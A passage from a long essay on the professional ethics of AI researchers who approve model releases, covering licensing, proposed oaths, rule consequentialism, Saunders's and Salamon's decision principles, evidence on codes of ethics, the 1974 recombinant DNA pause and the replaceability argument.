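The researcher who makes the final decision has that control, but most of her colleagues don't. Mittelstadt points out that people can seldom trace a fault in an AI system to one member of a team. Structural engineers have faced the same difficulty. In 1981 a walkway collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. According to Sharma, the primary engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that the engineer in charge of that part would catch any mistake. The primary engineer argued that each engineer was responsible for his own part of the work. The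 American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee disagreed, holding that an engineer who approves the final design with his seal is responsible for every structural element in it.

A profession can give one person responsibility that would otherwise be divided among too many people. If every release of an AI model needed one person's seal, that person would be answerable for the training data, the tests and the safeguards, so she would have to ask about all of them. A tester without a seal would have a smaller duty, perhaps to report her results honestly and refuse to sign a misleading evaluation.

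A patient chose the doctor she relies on and can find another, but members of the public who rely on AI researchers can't avoid being exposed to a catastrophe, even if they have never used the model and don't trust the company. This makes them more vulnerable than the patient, which seems a reason for researchers to owe them a stronger duty. Courts once held that many duties were owed only to people who had a contract with whoever harmed them, and Sharma describes how judges gradually abandoned this restriction. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a New York court let a man injured by a defective wheel recover damages from the carmaker, although he had bought his car from a dealer.

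How much the public has to rely on the researcher also depends on who else protects the public. A regulator that tested every model would reduce this reliance, but the regulator would still need honest information from the company.

The moral premise about protecting people is plausible, but it isn't specific to professions. Moreau asks us to imagine a fire in a library. You should help the others get out if you safely can, whether they are your students or strangers. Your role may explain why you are there, but it isn't the source of the duty. Similarly, a hobbyist who discovers that his home-made model can design a plague has the relevant knowledge and control, and the public depends on him, so he shouldn't publish the model, whatever he does for a living.

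This helps justify a norm that needs to cover people outside every professional body. A professional role may add a duty to look for danger. The hobbyist may have done nothing wrong if he had no reason to suspect a problem, but a researcher whose job is to approve releases should have tested for it. The role could also require researchers to put safety before their employer's wishes. Neither duty sets a threshold for acceptable risk.

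### When developers lack control

Paula Boddington, a philosopher who has written a book on codes of ethics for AI, sees a difficulty with such codes. She told Davey (2017), in *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*, that professional codes assume people have "an adequate level of control over their goods and services". An engineer whose building collapses can't use ignorance as an excuse, because she should have worked out mathematically that it would fall. AI developers often can't work out what their systems will do. When a system recommends the wrong medical treatment, Davey explains, they may truthfully say that they couldn't have anticipated the mistake.

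If a code can hold people responsible only for what they can control, it may impose few duties on AI developers. Boddington suggests that developers who can't guarantee control should at least be as open as possible about what they know, what they don't know and what the risks are.

Her comparison with buildings also supports a stronger conclusion, because an engineer who couldn't calculate whether a building would stand should keep it closed. The researcher can't control everything the model will do, but she can refuse to release it. Being unable to foresee a harm excuses her only if it was reasonable to go ahead anyway. Similarly, the common law has long held a tiger's owner liable when the tiger mauls someone, however good the cage was, because he chose to keep an animal that nobody can trust.

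Holding back everything we don't understand would go too far. Sharma points out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. They can do this responsibly because clinical trials have shown roughly how often the drugs cause harm, and a doctor can usually stop the treatment if a patient reacts badly. The decision should depend on whether people can limit the harm, which they can sometimes do without understanding the mechanism. An unpredictable model that suggests recipes will produce some bad dinners, but that isn't reason enough to keep it off the market.

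When a model might cause a catastrophe, testing can't yet show that the risk is tiny, so the lack of control is a strong reason to refuse. It is also a reason to prefer a limited release to open weights. Boddington's observation therefore strengthens the case for a norm about what developers release, even though it makes it harder to blame them for every bad outcome.

### What medicine has that AI development lacks

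By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt gave four reasons to doubt that such principles would work as well in AI as in medicine. AI developers lacked common aims and fiduciary duties (legal duties to put someone else's interests first), a professional history with settled norms, proven methods of putting principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

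AI development still largely lacks a common aim. Doctors are supposed to serve the patient's health, but AI companies, their customers and the people their systems affect often want different things. Mittelstadt observed that companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders. Some AI companies, including Anthropic, have since become public benefit corporations. This legal form requires directors to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, but members of the public can't sue them for getting the balance wrong.

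This difference may not matter much for the deployment norm, because engineers don't have patients either. A bridge designer works for a client who wants to save money, and the drivers who will cross the bridge don't pay her. Engineers' codes nevertheless put public safety first, so medicine may have been the wrong comparison for a duty to strangers.

Medicine and AI research also have different histories. The American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847, and the profession has revised its standards repeatedly, often after abuses. The *Belmont Report*, for example, followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI researchers have no comparable body of judgements about what their colleagues did wrong and what everyone must do differently.

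Methods have changed the most. Hospitals have ethics committees, detailed guidelines and experience with difficult cases, so a doctor rarely has to work out from first principles what "do no harm" requires. Leading AI companies now define dangerous levels of capability in advance, publish risk reports and sometimes admit outside reviewers, which gives researchers more definite guidance than a list of values. But Mittelstadt complained that AI lacked *proven* methods, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's report suggest it still does.

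Accountability has grown mainly for companies. The European Union's AI Act allows regulators to fine them, but individual developers still have no licence that could be revoked. Mittelstadt might not object to this emphasis, because he thought that professional ethics conveniently directs attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical businesses. He wanted an ethics of organisations as well. His concern is a fair reason not to rely mainly on one researcher's conscience to restrain a company that has strong reasons to release a system. He also proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who design facial recognition for the police.

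### Licensing AI engineers

Sharma proposes that anyone who builds commercial AI products in the United States should need a licence, preferably from a federal board. Applicants would study at accredited institutions and prove their competence. The board and professional associations would set technical and ethical standards, and engineers who broke them could face fines, further training, suspension or the loss of their licence.

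A licensed engineer could refuse an order to violate the standards. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would make the care dangerously poor. Sharma argues that, likewise, if the profession prohibited releasing open weights for highly capable models, Meta couldn't force its engineers to release them. The person who gave final approval to a product would answer for all the work behind it, as an engineer does when she puts her seal on a design.

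People harmed by a product could sue the engineer for malpractice. Courts would judge her by customary care, meaning what competent members of the profession ordinarily do, and would rely on other experts to define it. An engineer who held a minority opinion would be protected from liability as long as a responsible body of experts supported it. Sharma sees this as protecting careful engineers from juries who don't understand the technology.

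A malpractice standard for AI researchers might protect them too much because, as with the English test for medical negligence, a researcher could probably find respectable experts who thought the risk tiny. Courts should at least ask for the logic behind those experts' opinion. A disciplinary board is more promising than lawsuits because it could act before anyone is hurt, for instance by suspending an engineer who approved a release without the required tests.

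Sharma would exempt research laboratories and open-source communities from licensing, arguing that they don't build products for the public, just as a scientist studying a new treatment isn't practising medicine. This leaves a serious gap, because anyone can run a dangerous model once an academic publishes its weights, even though the academic may have no customers. If the licence covers only commercial products, it may also miss models that a company deploys only among its own staff.

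The best-known objection to licensing is that professions use it to protect themselves. Almost a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma takes the objection seriously and distinguishes three dangers. A profession may lower its own standards, fail to enforce them, or keep out competitors without good reason. Medical boards, for example, have too little money and too few staff to monitor doctors properly, and doctors' control of the boards has helped keep doctors scarce.

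Sharma's remedies include generous funding, open disciplinary proceedings and a board split equally between members of the profession and outsiders. A separate agency could enforce the standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accountants. Competition law would also help, because the Supreme Court ruled in a 2015 case about North Carolina's dental board that boards run by practitioners aren't automatically exempt from it.

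These are sensible precautions, but they might not be enough for AI. A few companies employ many of the people who understand the most capable models, and those people often own shares in their employers. They might write standards that only a large company could afford to meet, or standards weak enough to permit whatever their companies were about to release. Sharma responds to the worry about expensive standards by arguing that licensing individuals is better for competition than licensing companies, because an engineer can take her licence to a start-up. This doesn't address the worry about weak standards, which matters more for the deployment norm.

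Licensing would also take years, as Sharma accepts. Thousands of experts spent six years producing one edition of the manual that psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, and ChatGPT has existed for only four years.

### Whether a licence would free developers to refuse

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, make a different case for professional status. They say that developers face a social dilemma, in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but the personal consequences deter individuals from doing so. In their example, developers discover that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities, but fixing it would make the product perform worse. When they tell management, management may be indifferent or threaten to replace them. Strümke and colleagues based the example on conversations with developers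 who approached them at conferences, many of whom asked whether they should risk their jobs.

They propose a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium-risk or high-risk AI, with national organisations maintaining a register and a code. Developers who broke the code could lose their licences. An employer would gain little by dismissing a developer who refused to break it, because any replacement would have to follow it too. They argue that companies would also benefit, because ethical firms would no longer lose out to rivals whose developers were willing to behave badly.

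This works only if nearly everyone refuses. Suppose a company can ask 20 other people, one after another, to approve a release. If each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 refuse is only 12%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 82%. A licence could plausibly raise each person's chance of refusing from 90% to 99% when the violation is clear, as it might be with the hiring tool.

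It would do much less for the researcher. If the code only prohibited "serious risk", an optimistic colleague could approve the release in good conscience and keep his licence, so the code would need a trigger that didn't depend on each person's own estimate of the risk. A national licence also wouldn't bind developers abroad. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that professional codes may have less effect than they hope, and that even in medicine, doctors who refuse aren't fully protected.

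### Two proposed oaths

An oath is much easier to introduce than a licence. It also avoids Simmons's dispute with Hardimon, because people who swear an oath voluntarily accept its requirements.

OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* is a public draft from a University of Oxford project on theology and AI. OCTAI planned the oath for an invitation-only workshop where many participants were theologians, but intended it to suit secular people too. Signers can swear in the presence of God or "in the light of truth and my conscience".

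In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, the surgeon Suskind (2025) proposed a "Hinton Oath" of nine promises, named after Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control. She wrote the promises herself and offered them as a starting point for people who know the field better.

| | Oxford Oath | Hinton Oath |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Build "with restraint" and honour human dignity | Favour human agency and connection when unsure about harm |
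| Control | Make one's work "governable" | Don't create tools that people can't oversee, control or reverse |
| Honesty | Describe one's work honestly | Disclose data sources, and don't build systems designed to deceive |
| Before deployment | No specific promise | Ask who benefits, who bears the risks and what the long-term consequences are |
| Refusal | None | Two promises not to build certain systems, but none about deployment |

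The open letter that serves as the Oxford Oath's preamble commits signers to avoid development that imposes "reckless or irreversible harm". It also commits them to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" when their conscience conflicts with their profession's demands. The letter acknowledges that some people are much freer to speak out than others. This is realistic about the pressures on employees, but a signer could arguably keep her word by voicing her doubts about a release and then approving it.

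The Hinton Oath is stricter about building AI than about releasing it. Its promise not to create uncontrollable tools makes Boddington's worry about control a reason to refuse to build a system, and it would rule out open weights if "reversed" includes recalling a model. But the promise has no exception for harmless systems, so read literally, it would forbid an open-weights model that only suggests recipes. Once someone has built a system that the oath allows, she has to ask who bears the risks of deploying it, but she doesn't promise to act on the answer.

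If the researcher had sworn the Oxford Oath, she could tell her managers about the one-in-five estimate and still sign the release. Under the Hinton Oath, she would first have to decide whether the model is a tool that people can control. Her optimistic colleague would say it is, because the company can switch it off, but her pessimistic colleague would say the company may try to do so too late.

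## The consequences of having the norm

Nobody knows whether fewer people would die if AI researchers swore either oath. The answer matters because good consequences might justify the deployment norm even if AI research isn't a proper profession and nobody can obtain the public's consent. But a norm can also do harm by holding back useful models or making a careless company look responsible.

### One release and a rule about releases

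The consequences of a single release are mainly the lives the model saves and the chance that it kills people. The consequences of a norm about releases include the results of every launch it stops, delays or allows, and whatever companies do because they expect researchers to follow it, such as running more tests. A researcher could be right that her own model would do more good than harm and still have reason to want a rule that stops researchers from acting on such opinions.

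Under act consequentialism, an act is wrong if the person could have done something with better results. Rule consequentialism instead judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) suggests assuming that about 90% of people accept the rules, because a society where everyone obeyed would not need rules about punishment. It also counts the effort of teaching a rule, so a simple rule can be preferable to a subtler one that would work slightly better once learned.

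*Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) uses punishment to show why justifying a rule differs from justifying an act. A boy asks his father why a man went to jail, and the father answers that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father will say that it protects the public. A judge has to give the first kind of answer and a legislator the second. Good consequences can therefore justify a system of punishment without entitling a judge to sentence people according to what would do the most good.

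Critics objected that utilitarians would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if this would deter a wave of crime. Rawls replied that such a decision would require an institution, which he called "telishment", that let officials frame an innocent person whenever they thought it best for society. Even if one hanging might look useful, the institution almost certainly wouldn't be, because officials would be hard to keep in check and people would wonder whether each convict was really guilty and whether they might be next.

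We can treat AI releases in the same way. We can ask whether the staff of AI companies should have the power to expose everyone to a serious risk whenever they judge the benefits to be larger, rather than whether the researcher should release this model. Many staff own shares in their employers, outsiders can't see most of the evidence, and one mistake could kill very many people. It would be hard to defend giving them that power, even if they would sometimes use it well.

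Rawls distinguished two ways of understanding rules. On the summary view, a rule records how similar cases have turned out, and anyone may set it aside when a case seems different. On the practice view, rules create an activity and the positions people hold in it. A baseball batter can't ask for a fourth strike on the grounds that it would be best on the whole this time. Promising is also a practice. People make promises to give up the freedom to decide later on the merits, so that others can plan. Rawls did allow people to break a promise if keeping it would have extremely severe consequences.

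The deployment norm doesn't yet fit the practice view very well. People can release a model without any rules about releases, just as they can swing a piece of wood without playing baseball. Until the field has something like an official sign-off, the norm is closer to a rule of thumb, which a researcher may reconsider whenever her case looks unusual. If her signature meant "this model meets the standard", she couldn't honestly sign for a model that failed it, even if she expected the release to do good.

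### When breaking the rule would do more good

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, asked why anyone who cares about consequences should keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. He thought that if we value the rule only for its results, keeping it in such a case is superstitious rule worship. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people, the drugs would save 50,000, and the researcher's most optimistic colleague is right that the risk is one in a million. If she refused, she would let 50,000 people die to prevent one expected death.

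Smart was imagining someone who has worked out the consequences correctly and impartially, but the researcher can't know that she has done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people often lack the information they need, that getting it may not be worthwhile, and that people make mistakes, especially when they are in a hurry or have something to gain. Other people may also stop trusting anyone who will break a rule whenever doing so seems to have better consequences, though philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. For such reasons, even most act consequentialists advise people to follow rules in everyday life.

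An invented example shows how a strict norm can do better than case-by-case judgement. Suppose AI companies propose to release 1,000 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Each harmless model would save 1,000 lives, and each dangerous one would kill a million people. When researchers decide case by case, they release all the harmless models and block 80% of the dangerous ones. Under a strict norm, they block 99% of the dangerous models but also 30% of the harmless ones.

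| | Case by case | Strict norm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless models released | 990 | 693 |
| Lives saved | 990,000 | 693,000 |
| Dangerous models released, on average | 2 | 0.1 |
| Deaths, on average | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Net effect on lives | −1,010,000 | +593,000 |

The norm blocks 297 releases that would have done good, and Smart could object to each of them, but nobody can identify those 297 in advance. The result depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, deciding case by case would save about 799,000 lives overall and the norm about 689,000. With these error rates, the norm does better if more than about one proposed release in 630 is dangerous. Nobody has good data on how often real models are dangerous or how often researchers misjudge them, so this argument for the norm is only as reliable as our guesses about both.

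A critic might try to improve the norm by adding "unless the benefits are larger". With enough exceptions like this, rule consequentialism would require exactly what act consequentialism does, and the rule would be pointless. The encyclopedia replies that long lists of exceptions take a lot of effort to teach and give people too many chances to convince themselves that one applies. This seems especially true in a company whose staff would profit from the exception.

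Rule consequentialists usually accept a rule that people must prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules to do so. In AI, both sides can appeal to this rule. The researcher could refuse in order to prevent a catastrophe, while her chief executive could insist that the model is needed to stop the next pandemic. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, argues that some vagueness about what counts as a disaster doesn't weaken the theory. That may be right about a theory of morality, but a vague exception in a professional norm is easy to abuse. If the deployment norm has an exception for disasters, people outside the company should decide when it applies.

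### Saunders's principles for high-risk decisions

*Principles for the AGI Race* (Saunders, 2024) proposes rules of this kind. Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than people. When OpenAI was discussing its Preparedness Framework, the first draft didn't say whether the company would release a model it had rated a critical risk. That category included models that could help someone create a biological threat capable of killing millions. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a model. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI committed not to release models rated high or critical unless it could reduce the risk. However, the chief executive remained the main decision maker and could overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders eventually resigned.

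He thinks that people who simply choose whatever seems best overlook ways their own thinking may be mistaken or corrupt. He therefore looks for principles that limit the damage when the person following them is wrong, and says this approach is closer to rule consequentialism. His principles for high-risk decisions apply whenever there are reasonable arguments that an option carries some risk of disaster, as there clearly are for the researcher's release.

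One principle is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At a minimum, some of those deciding should have no conflict of interest. Saunders also distrusts people who have spent years building a system and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong. A commenter replied that people who answer to a very broad public end up following its lowest common denominator, and preferred a small group of trusted auditors whose work is public. For a release that endangers the whole public, a legislature could combine the two ideas by choosing the auditors.

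The other principle is not to impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". A company should write down a case that covers the harms to the rest of society and examines the benefits as rigorously as the risks, then submit it to independent reviewers. Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence the case might contain. A mathematical proof of safety would be best, but he thinks it is impossible for AI. A safety argument that scientists broadly accept, backed by tests, ranks fairly high. The common practice of finding a dangerous behaviour and patching it ranks much lower, because developers who don't understand a fault can't tell how many similar ones remain. The weakest evidence is "vibes", meaning people have tried the system a little and think it is probably fine.

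The benefits should also exceed the costs by a wide margin, in case the company has miscalculated. Saunders says that a ratio of 1.1 isn't enough but that 10 might be, if the company is confident that it isn't making tenfold errors. If the researcher's model would save 50,000 lives, the margin lowers the highest acceptable risk as follows:

| The catastrophe would kill | Benefits only have to match costs | Benefits have to be ten times the costs |
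|---|---|---|
| A million people | 5% | 0.5% |
| Everyone | One in 160,000 | One in 1.6 million |

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the tenfold margin would block the release even if the risk were one in a million, as her most optimistic colleague estimates. The condition about errors is even harder to meet, because her colleagues' estimates differ so widely that she can hardly be confident her own is right to within a factor of ten.

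One commenter thought a tenfold margin would probably cripple many companies, since most honest and responsible ones could never take an action in AI that imposed large harms, but said the policy might still be good. This objection is serious if less scrupulous companies would carry on, but otherwise it mostly describes the margin's purpose. Another commenter suggested looking less at the ratio and more at how many people without a stake in the outcome had thought carefully about the decision and whether they agreed.

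Saunders then gave up the figure, at least for percentage points of existential risk. He suggested that he instead wanted something like a 95% chance that the decision would do more good than harm, after allowing for bias. He remained suspicious of any release whose harms and benefits exactly balanced.

The new test is easier to meet in ordinary cases, but it doesn't account for how bad the other 5% could be. Imagine a company that is 96% confident that its model's chance of killing everyone is one in a million, and 4% confident that it is one in five. If the model would save 50,000 lives, the release passes the test, because it is 96% likely to save more lives in expectation than it costs. But the overall chance of extinction is about 0.8%, or 64 million expected deaths. Saunders would presumably refuse to release the model, since he thinks even a one-in-1,000 chance of doom would probably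 have been too high for the first atomic bomb test. A workable norm therefore needs a ceiling on the risk as well as a test of net benefit.

### Salamon's heuristic and what it collides with

Salamon (2025) is also sceptical of calculating consequences directly. In *Ethical Design Patterns*, she compares ethical rules to the design patterns programmers use to keep large programs simple enough to understand. She argues that good rules let people act without constantly getting in one another's way.

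Her example of a well-made rule is the one against drunk driving. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving helped spread phrases such as "Friends don't let friends drive drunk", which made it less awkward to ask a friend for the car keys. The idea of a designated driver also gave everyone a way to get home.

Salamon would like a similar rule for AI, that we probably shouldn't let companies build something if most experts give it a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. She finds this rule nearly obvious, yet hard to support wholeheartedly, even for herself. She thinks this is because it conflicts with other rules that people have good reasons to value. One is against giving governments central control over technology or research, because they may use it to oppress people. Others are in favour of economic progress and of taking seriously any technology that might save billions of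 lives. People who value these rules worry that a movement against dangerous AI would violate them once it gained strength.

Salamon thinks people need "bridging" rules that say what to do when two good rules conflict. In Judaism, for example, people should break the Sabbath if doing so might save a life. Advocates of AI safety could insist that survival comes first, and she accepts that this might sometimes be best. But insisting on it would turn people who fear tyranny into opponents, and politicians who wanted power for other reasons could use AI safety as a pretext. Advocates might also become worse at noticing threats to freedom.

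A professional norm could be a bridge of this kind. It can allow research to continue while forbidding dangerous releases. Researchers enforce it on one another, so it gives the government no new powers, which is an advantage over a ban for anyone who mainly fears central control. It does less to satisfy people who mainly want progress, because a norm can also delay benefits such as new drugs.

Salamon's rule may also apply less often than she expects. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was no higher than 10% on any version of the question, so it wasn't true that "most experts" put the risk above 10%. Many did, but a rule that applied whenever many experts were worried would be much stricter than the one she wrote.

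Readers of *Ethical Design Patterns* raised two other difficulties. One pointed out that people reached no consensus against cigarettes, leaded petrol or ozone-destroying chemicals until these had done a great deal of visible damage, although evidence of the danger existed much earlier. This reader doubted that better ethical rules would have helped, and blamed the delay on a lack of undeniable evidence and the political advantages of concentrated industries. The objection is strong in the case of extinction, because people can't wait for visible damage. Salamon conceded that she shouldn't expect a consensus, but still thought that competing values get in the way more with AI than they did with the ozone layer.

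The second difficulty is that "we shouldn't let companies build it" doesn't give anyone a specific action to take. Someone whose friend is drunk can take the keys, but it isn't clear who "we" are or how we would stop a company. Salamon answered that some rules only help people notice that something is wrong, and that other rules can guide their response. The deployment norm does better here because it forbids a particular person to approve a particular release.

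### What the norm would cost

A norm that delays useful models will lead to deaths that those models would have prevented. If the researcher's model would save 50,000 people over ten years, or about 5,000 a year, a year's delay would lead to roughly 5,000 more deaths. Counting only expected deaths, the delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people by more than half a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a reduction of one in 1.6 million would be enough.

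Delay does far more harm if the system is as useful as some people hope superintelligence would be. A system that could prevent every death would save 62 million people a year, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. A year's delay would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to make up for those deaths. Someone who expects large benefits and thinks the risk is low could reasonably think that the norm does more harm than good.

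These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients who would have lived. If a company waits a year and learns nothing about its model, patients die and nobody is safer. The norm is much easier to defend if a refusal leads to something useful, such as better tests, stronger safeguards or a limited release to vetted chemists.

Companies can also adopt codes for the sake of appearance. The business researchers Greg Wood and Malcolm Rimmer observed that codes of ethics have become popular because they help organisations appear ethical, though they thought codes could also be a useful starting point. A company might adopt the deployment norm, define "serious risk" so that none of its own models qualified, and cite the norm whenever lawmakers proposed something stricter. Suppose a law would have halved the risk from AI, but legislators delay it because of a code that cuts the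 risk by only a tenth. People are then in more danger than they would have been without the code. One way to tell whether a norm constrains a company is to check whether it has ever stopped a release the company wanted.

### Whether codes change what people do

The norm will have these consequences only if researchers follow it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code most relevant to AI researchers. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

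Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each one, they could choose between two actions or say they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among either students or professionals.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write software that evaded tests, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't. Twelve students were willing, but none of them were among the 19 who mentioned having heard of the scandal. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than codes of ethics do, though students who follow such news may already have cared more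 about ethics.

The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. With groups this small, it had at best about a one-in-six chance of detecting a change of ten percentage points in the professionals' answers to a single question. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the study measured what the ACM code adds to a general reminder about ethics. Finally, participants only said what they would do in a fictional company, where nobody would punish them for breaking the code or support them for following it.

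Other research is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. In 2008, Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of business codes. About a third found that codes were effective, another third found no significant effect, most of the rest found weak or mixed effects, and one found that a code could make things worse.

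A 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño may explain part of this disagreement. Drawing on more than 30 years of research, they found that having a code made no detectable difference to unethical choices once they controlled for other features of the organisation, whereas enforcing it was associated with much better behaviour. Companies that enforce their codes may be better run in other ways, so enforcement may not account for all of the difference.

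Reminding people of moral rules doesn't seem to be enough either. In an experiment published in 2008, people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a puzzle task than people who had recalled books they read at school. When 25 laboratories repeated it with 5,786 participants in all, the main analysis found no such benefit.

So the researcher's company shouldn't expect much from posting the deployment norm on its website. A norm that colleagues enforce may work better, but few of these studies tested anything like that, and none concerned a decision that could kill a million people.

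### The pause on recombinant DNA research

Scientists have occasionally acted together to hold back dangerous work. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after other scientists warned him about it.

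The pause lasted about seven months, and Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had respected it. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger, while the most hazardous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976.

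This is good evidence that researchers can follow a restrictive norm without a law, but much weaker evidence that the norm saved anyone. Decades of experiments have led to no known harm to public health, which might mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was never great. The norm's drawbacks were probably modest. Scientists first made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients may have waited some months longer for it because of the norm.

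Several features of the pause made it easier to keep than the deployment norm would be. The letter named types of experiment, so it applied even to a scientist who was sure that his own work was safe. Only a limited number of laboratories could do the experiments, many of them depended on public grants, and no company had a product waiting for launch. Restraint became harder once the commercial value of the work was clear. In 1977 it came out that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, had used a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH certified it for such work.

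The public had almost no part in the original decision. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied the risks. The panel eventually recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. The scientists' self-restraint had not settled whether people living nearby would accept the remaining risk.

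Biologists could also test whether their fears were justified. In the late 1970s, NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, and NIH relaxed its rules. If AI researchers paused a release, they would need a similar way to measure the danger, or they wouldn't know when to end the pause.

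## Whether a researcher may take part because others would do the work anyway

In 1974 a biologist who postponed a dangerous experiment could expect other laboratories to postpone it too, but the researcher with a model to release can't expect others to hold back. If she refuses to approve it, her company can ask the colleague who puts the risk at one in a million, and he will sign. Even if the whole company held back, a rival might release a similar model within months. She may well wonder what refusing would achieve besides the loss of her job.

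The replaceability argument is the argument that taking part in harmful work is permissible because someone else would otherwise do it. Its simplest form has three premises:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the work.
2. If someone else does the work, the outcome will be no better than if I do it.
3. I may take part in harmful work if refusing wouldn't improve the outcome.
4. So I may take part.

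A researcher might make the stronger claim that their replacement would be more reckless, so refusing would make things worse. If that is true, perhaps the researcher ought to take part. The claim that refusing changes nothing requires only a willing replacement, but this one also requires that the researcher would do the work better, and would still do so after a few years in the job.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people and the researcher puts the risk at 7%, the mean of her three colleagues' estimates. The release would then lead to 70,000 expected deaths and save 50,000 lives, an expected net loss of 20,000 lives. If her refusal has even a 1% chance of stopping the release, refusing saves 200 lives on average. So she can be almost certain that her refusal will change nothing and still have a strong reason to refuse.

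Now suppose she can add safeguards that cut the risk from 7% to 6% if she stays in charge. That saves 10,000 lives on average, and refusing is better only if it has more than a 50% chance of stopping the release. But if her safeguards would cut the risk only to 6.99%, staying saves 100 lives on average, half as many as a refusal with a 1% chance of stopping it. The answer depends heavily on how much influence she thinks she has, and she has an interest in believing it is large.

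### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job supports the family but puts some strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without him, and that the post would go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would push the work along faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

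A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams disagreed, arguing that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, whereas utilitarianism makes us equally responsible for whatever we fail to prevent. George's duty would then depend on the plans of a man he has never met. He might be free to refuse if the keen young chemist found a post elsewhere, but would have to accept if the chemist applied again. Williams thought it absurd to expect someone to set aside a conviction on which he has built his life whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences, and he called this an attack on George's integrity.

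Williams argued that a utilitarian can't justify George's refusal by counting how miserable he would be in the laboratory. If taking the job is right, George's guilt about it is a mistake by utilitarian standards, and a consistent utilitarian should give it little or no weight.

Williams paired George with Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots the other one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, so he didn't believe that integrity always outweighs the consequences.

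Integrity gives the researcher a good reason to refuse if opposing dangerous releases is central to her life. But it is a poor basis for a professional norm because it protects whatever convictions a person has. The norm must also bind a colleague who has devoted his career to bringing people powerful AI, and he could say that refusing would betray everything he has worked for.

### Glover's reply

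The philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the argument more fully in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the authorised Polish translation of a 1975 paper whose title means "It makes no difference whether I do this or that". He points out that the argument would excuse working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since somebody else can always be found to do it. Yet he finds it very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their results.

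Glover begins with people who say their contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so the next week each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it. The same reasoning applies to the hundreds of people who help build and launch an AI model, and it is a reply to any of them who says that one engineer's work hardly counts.

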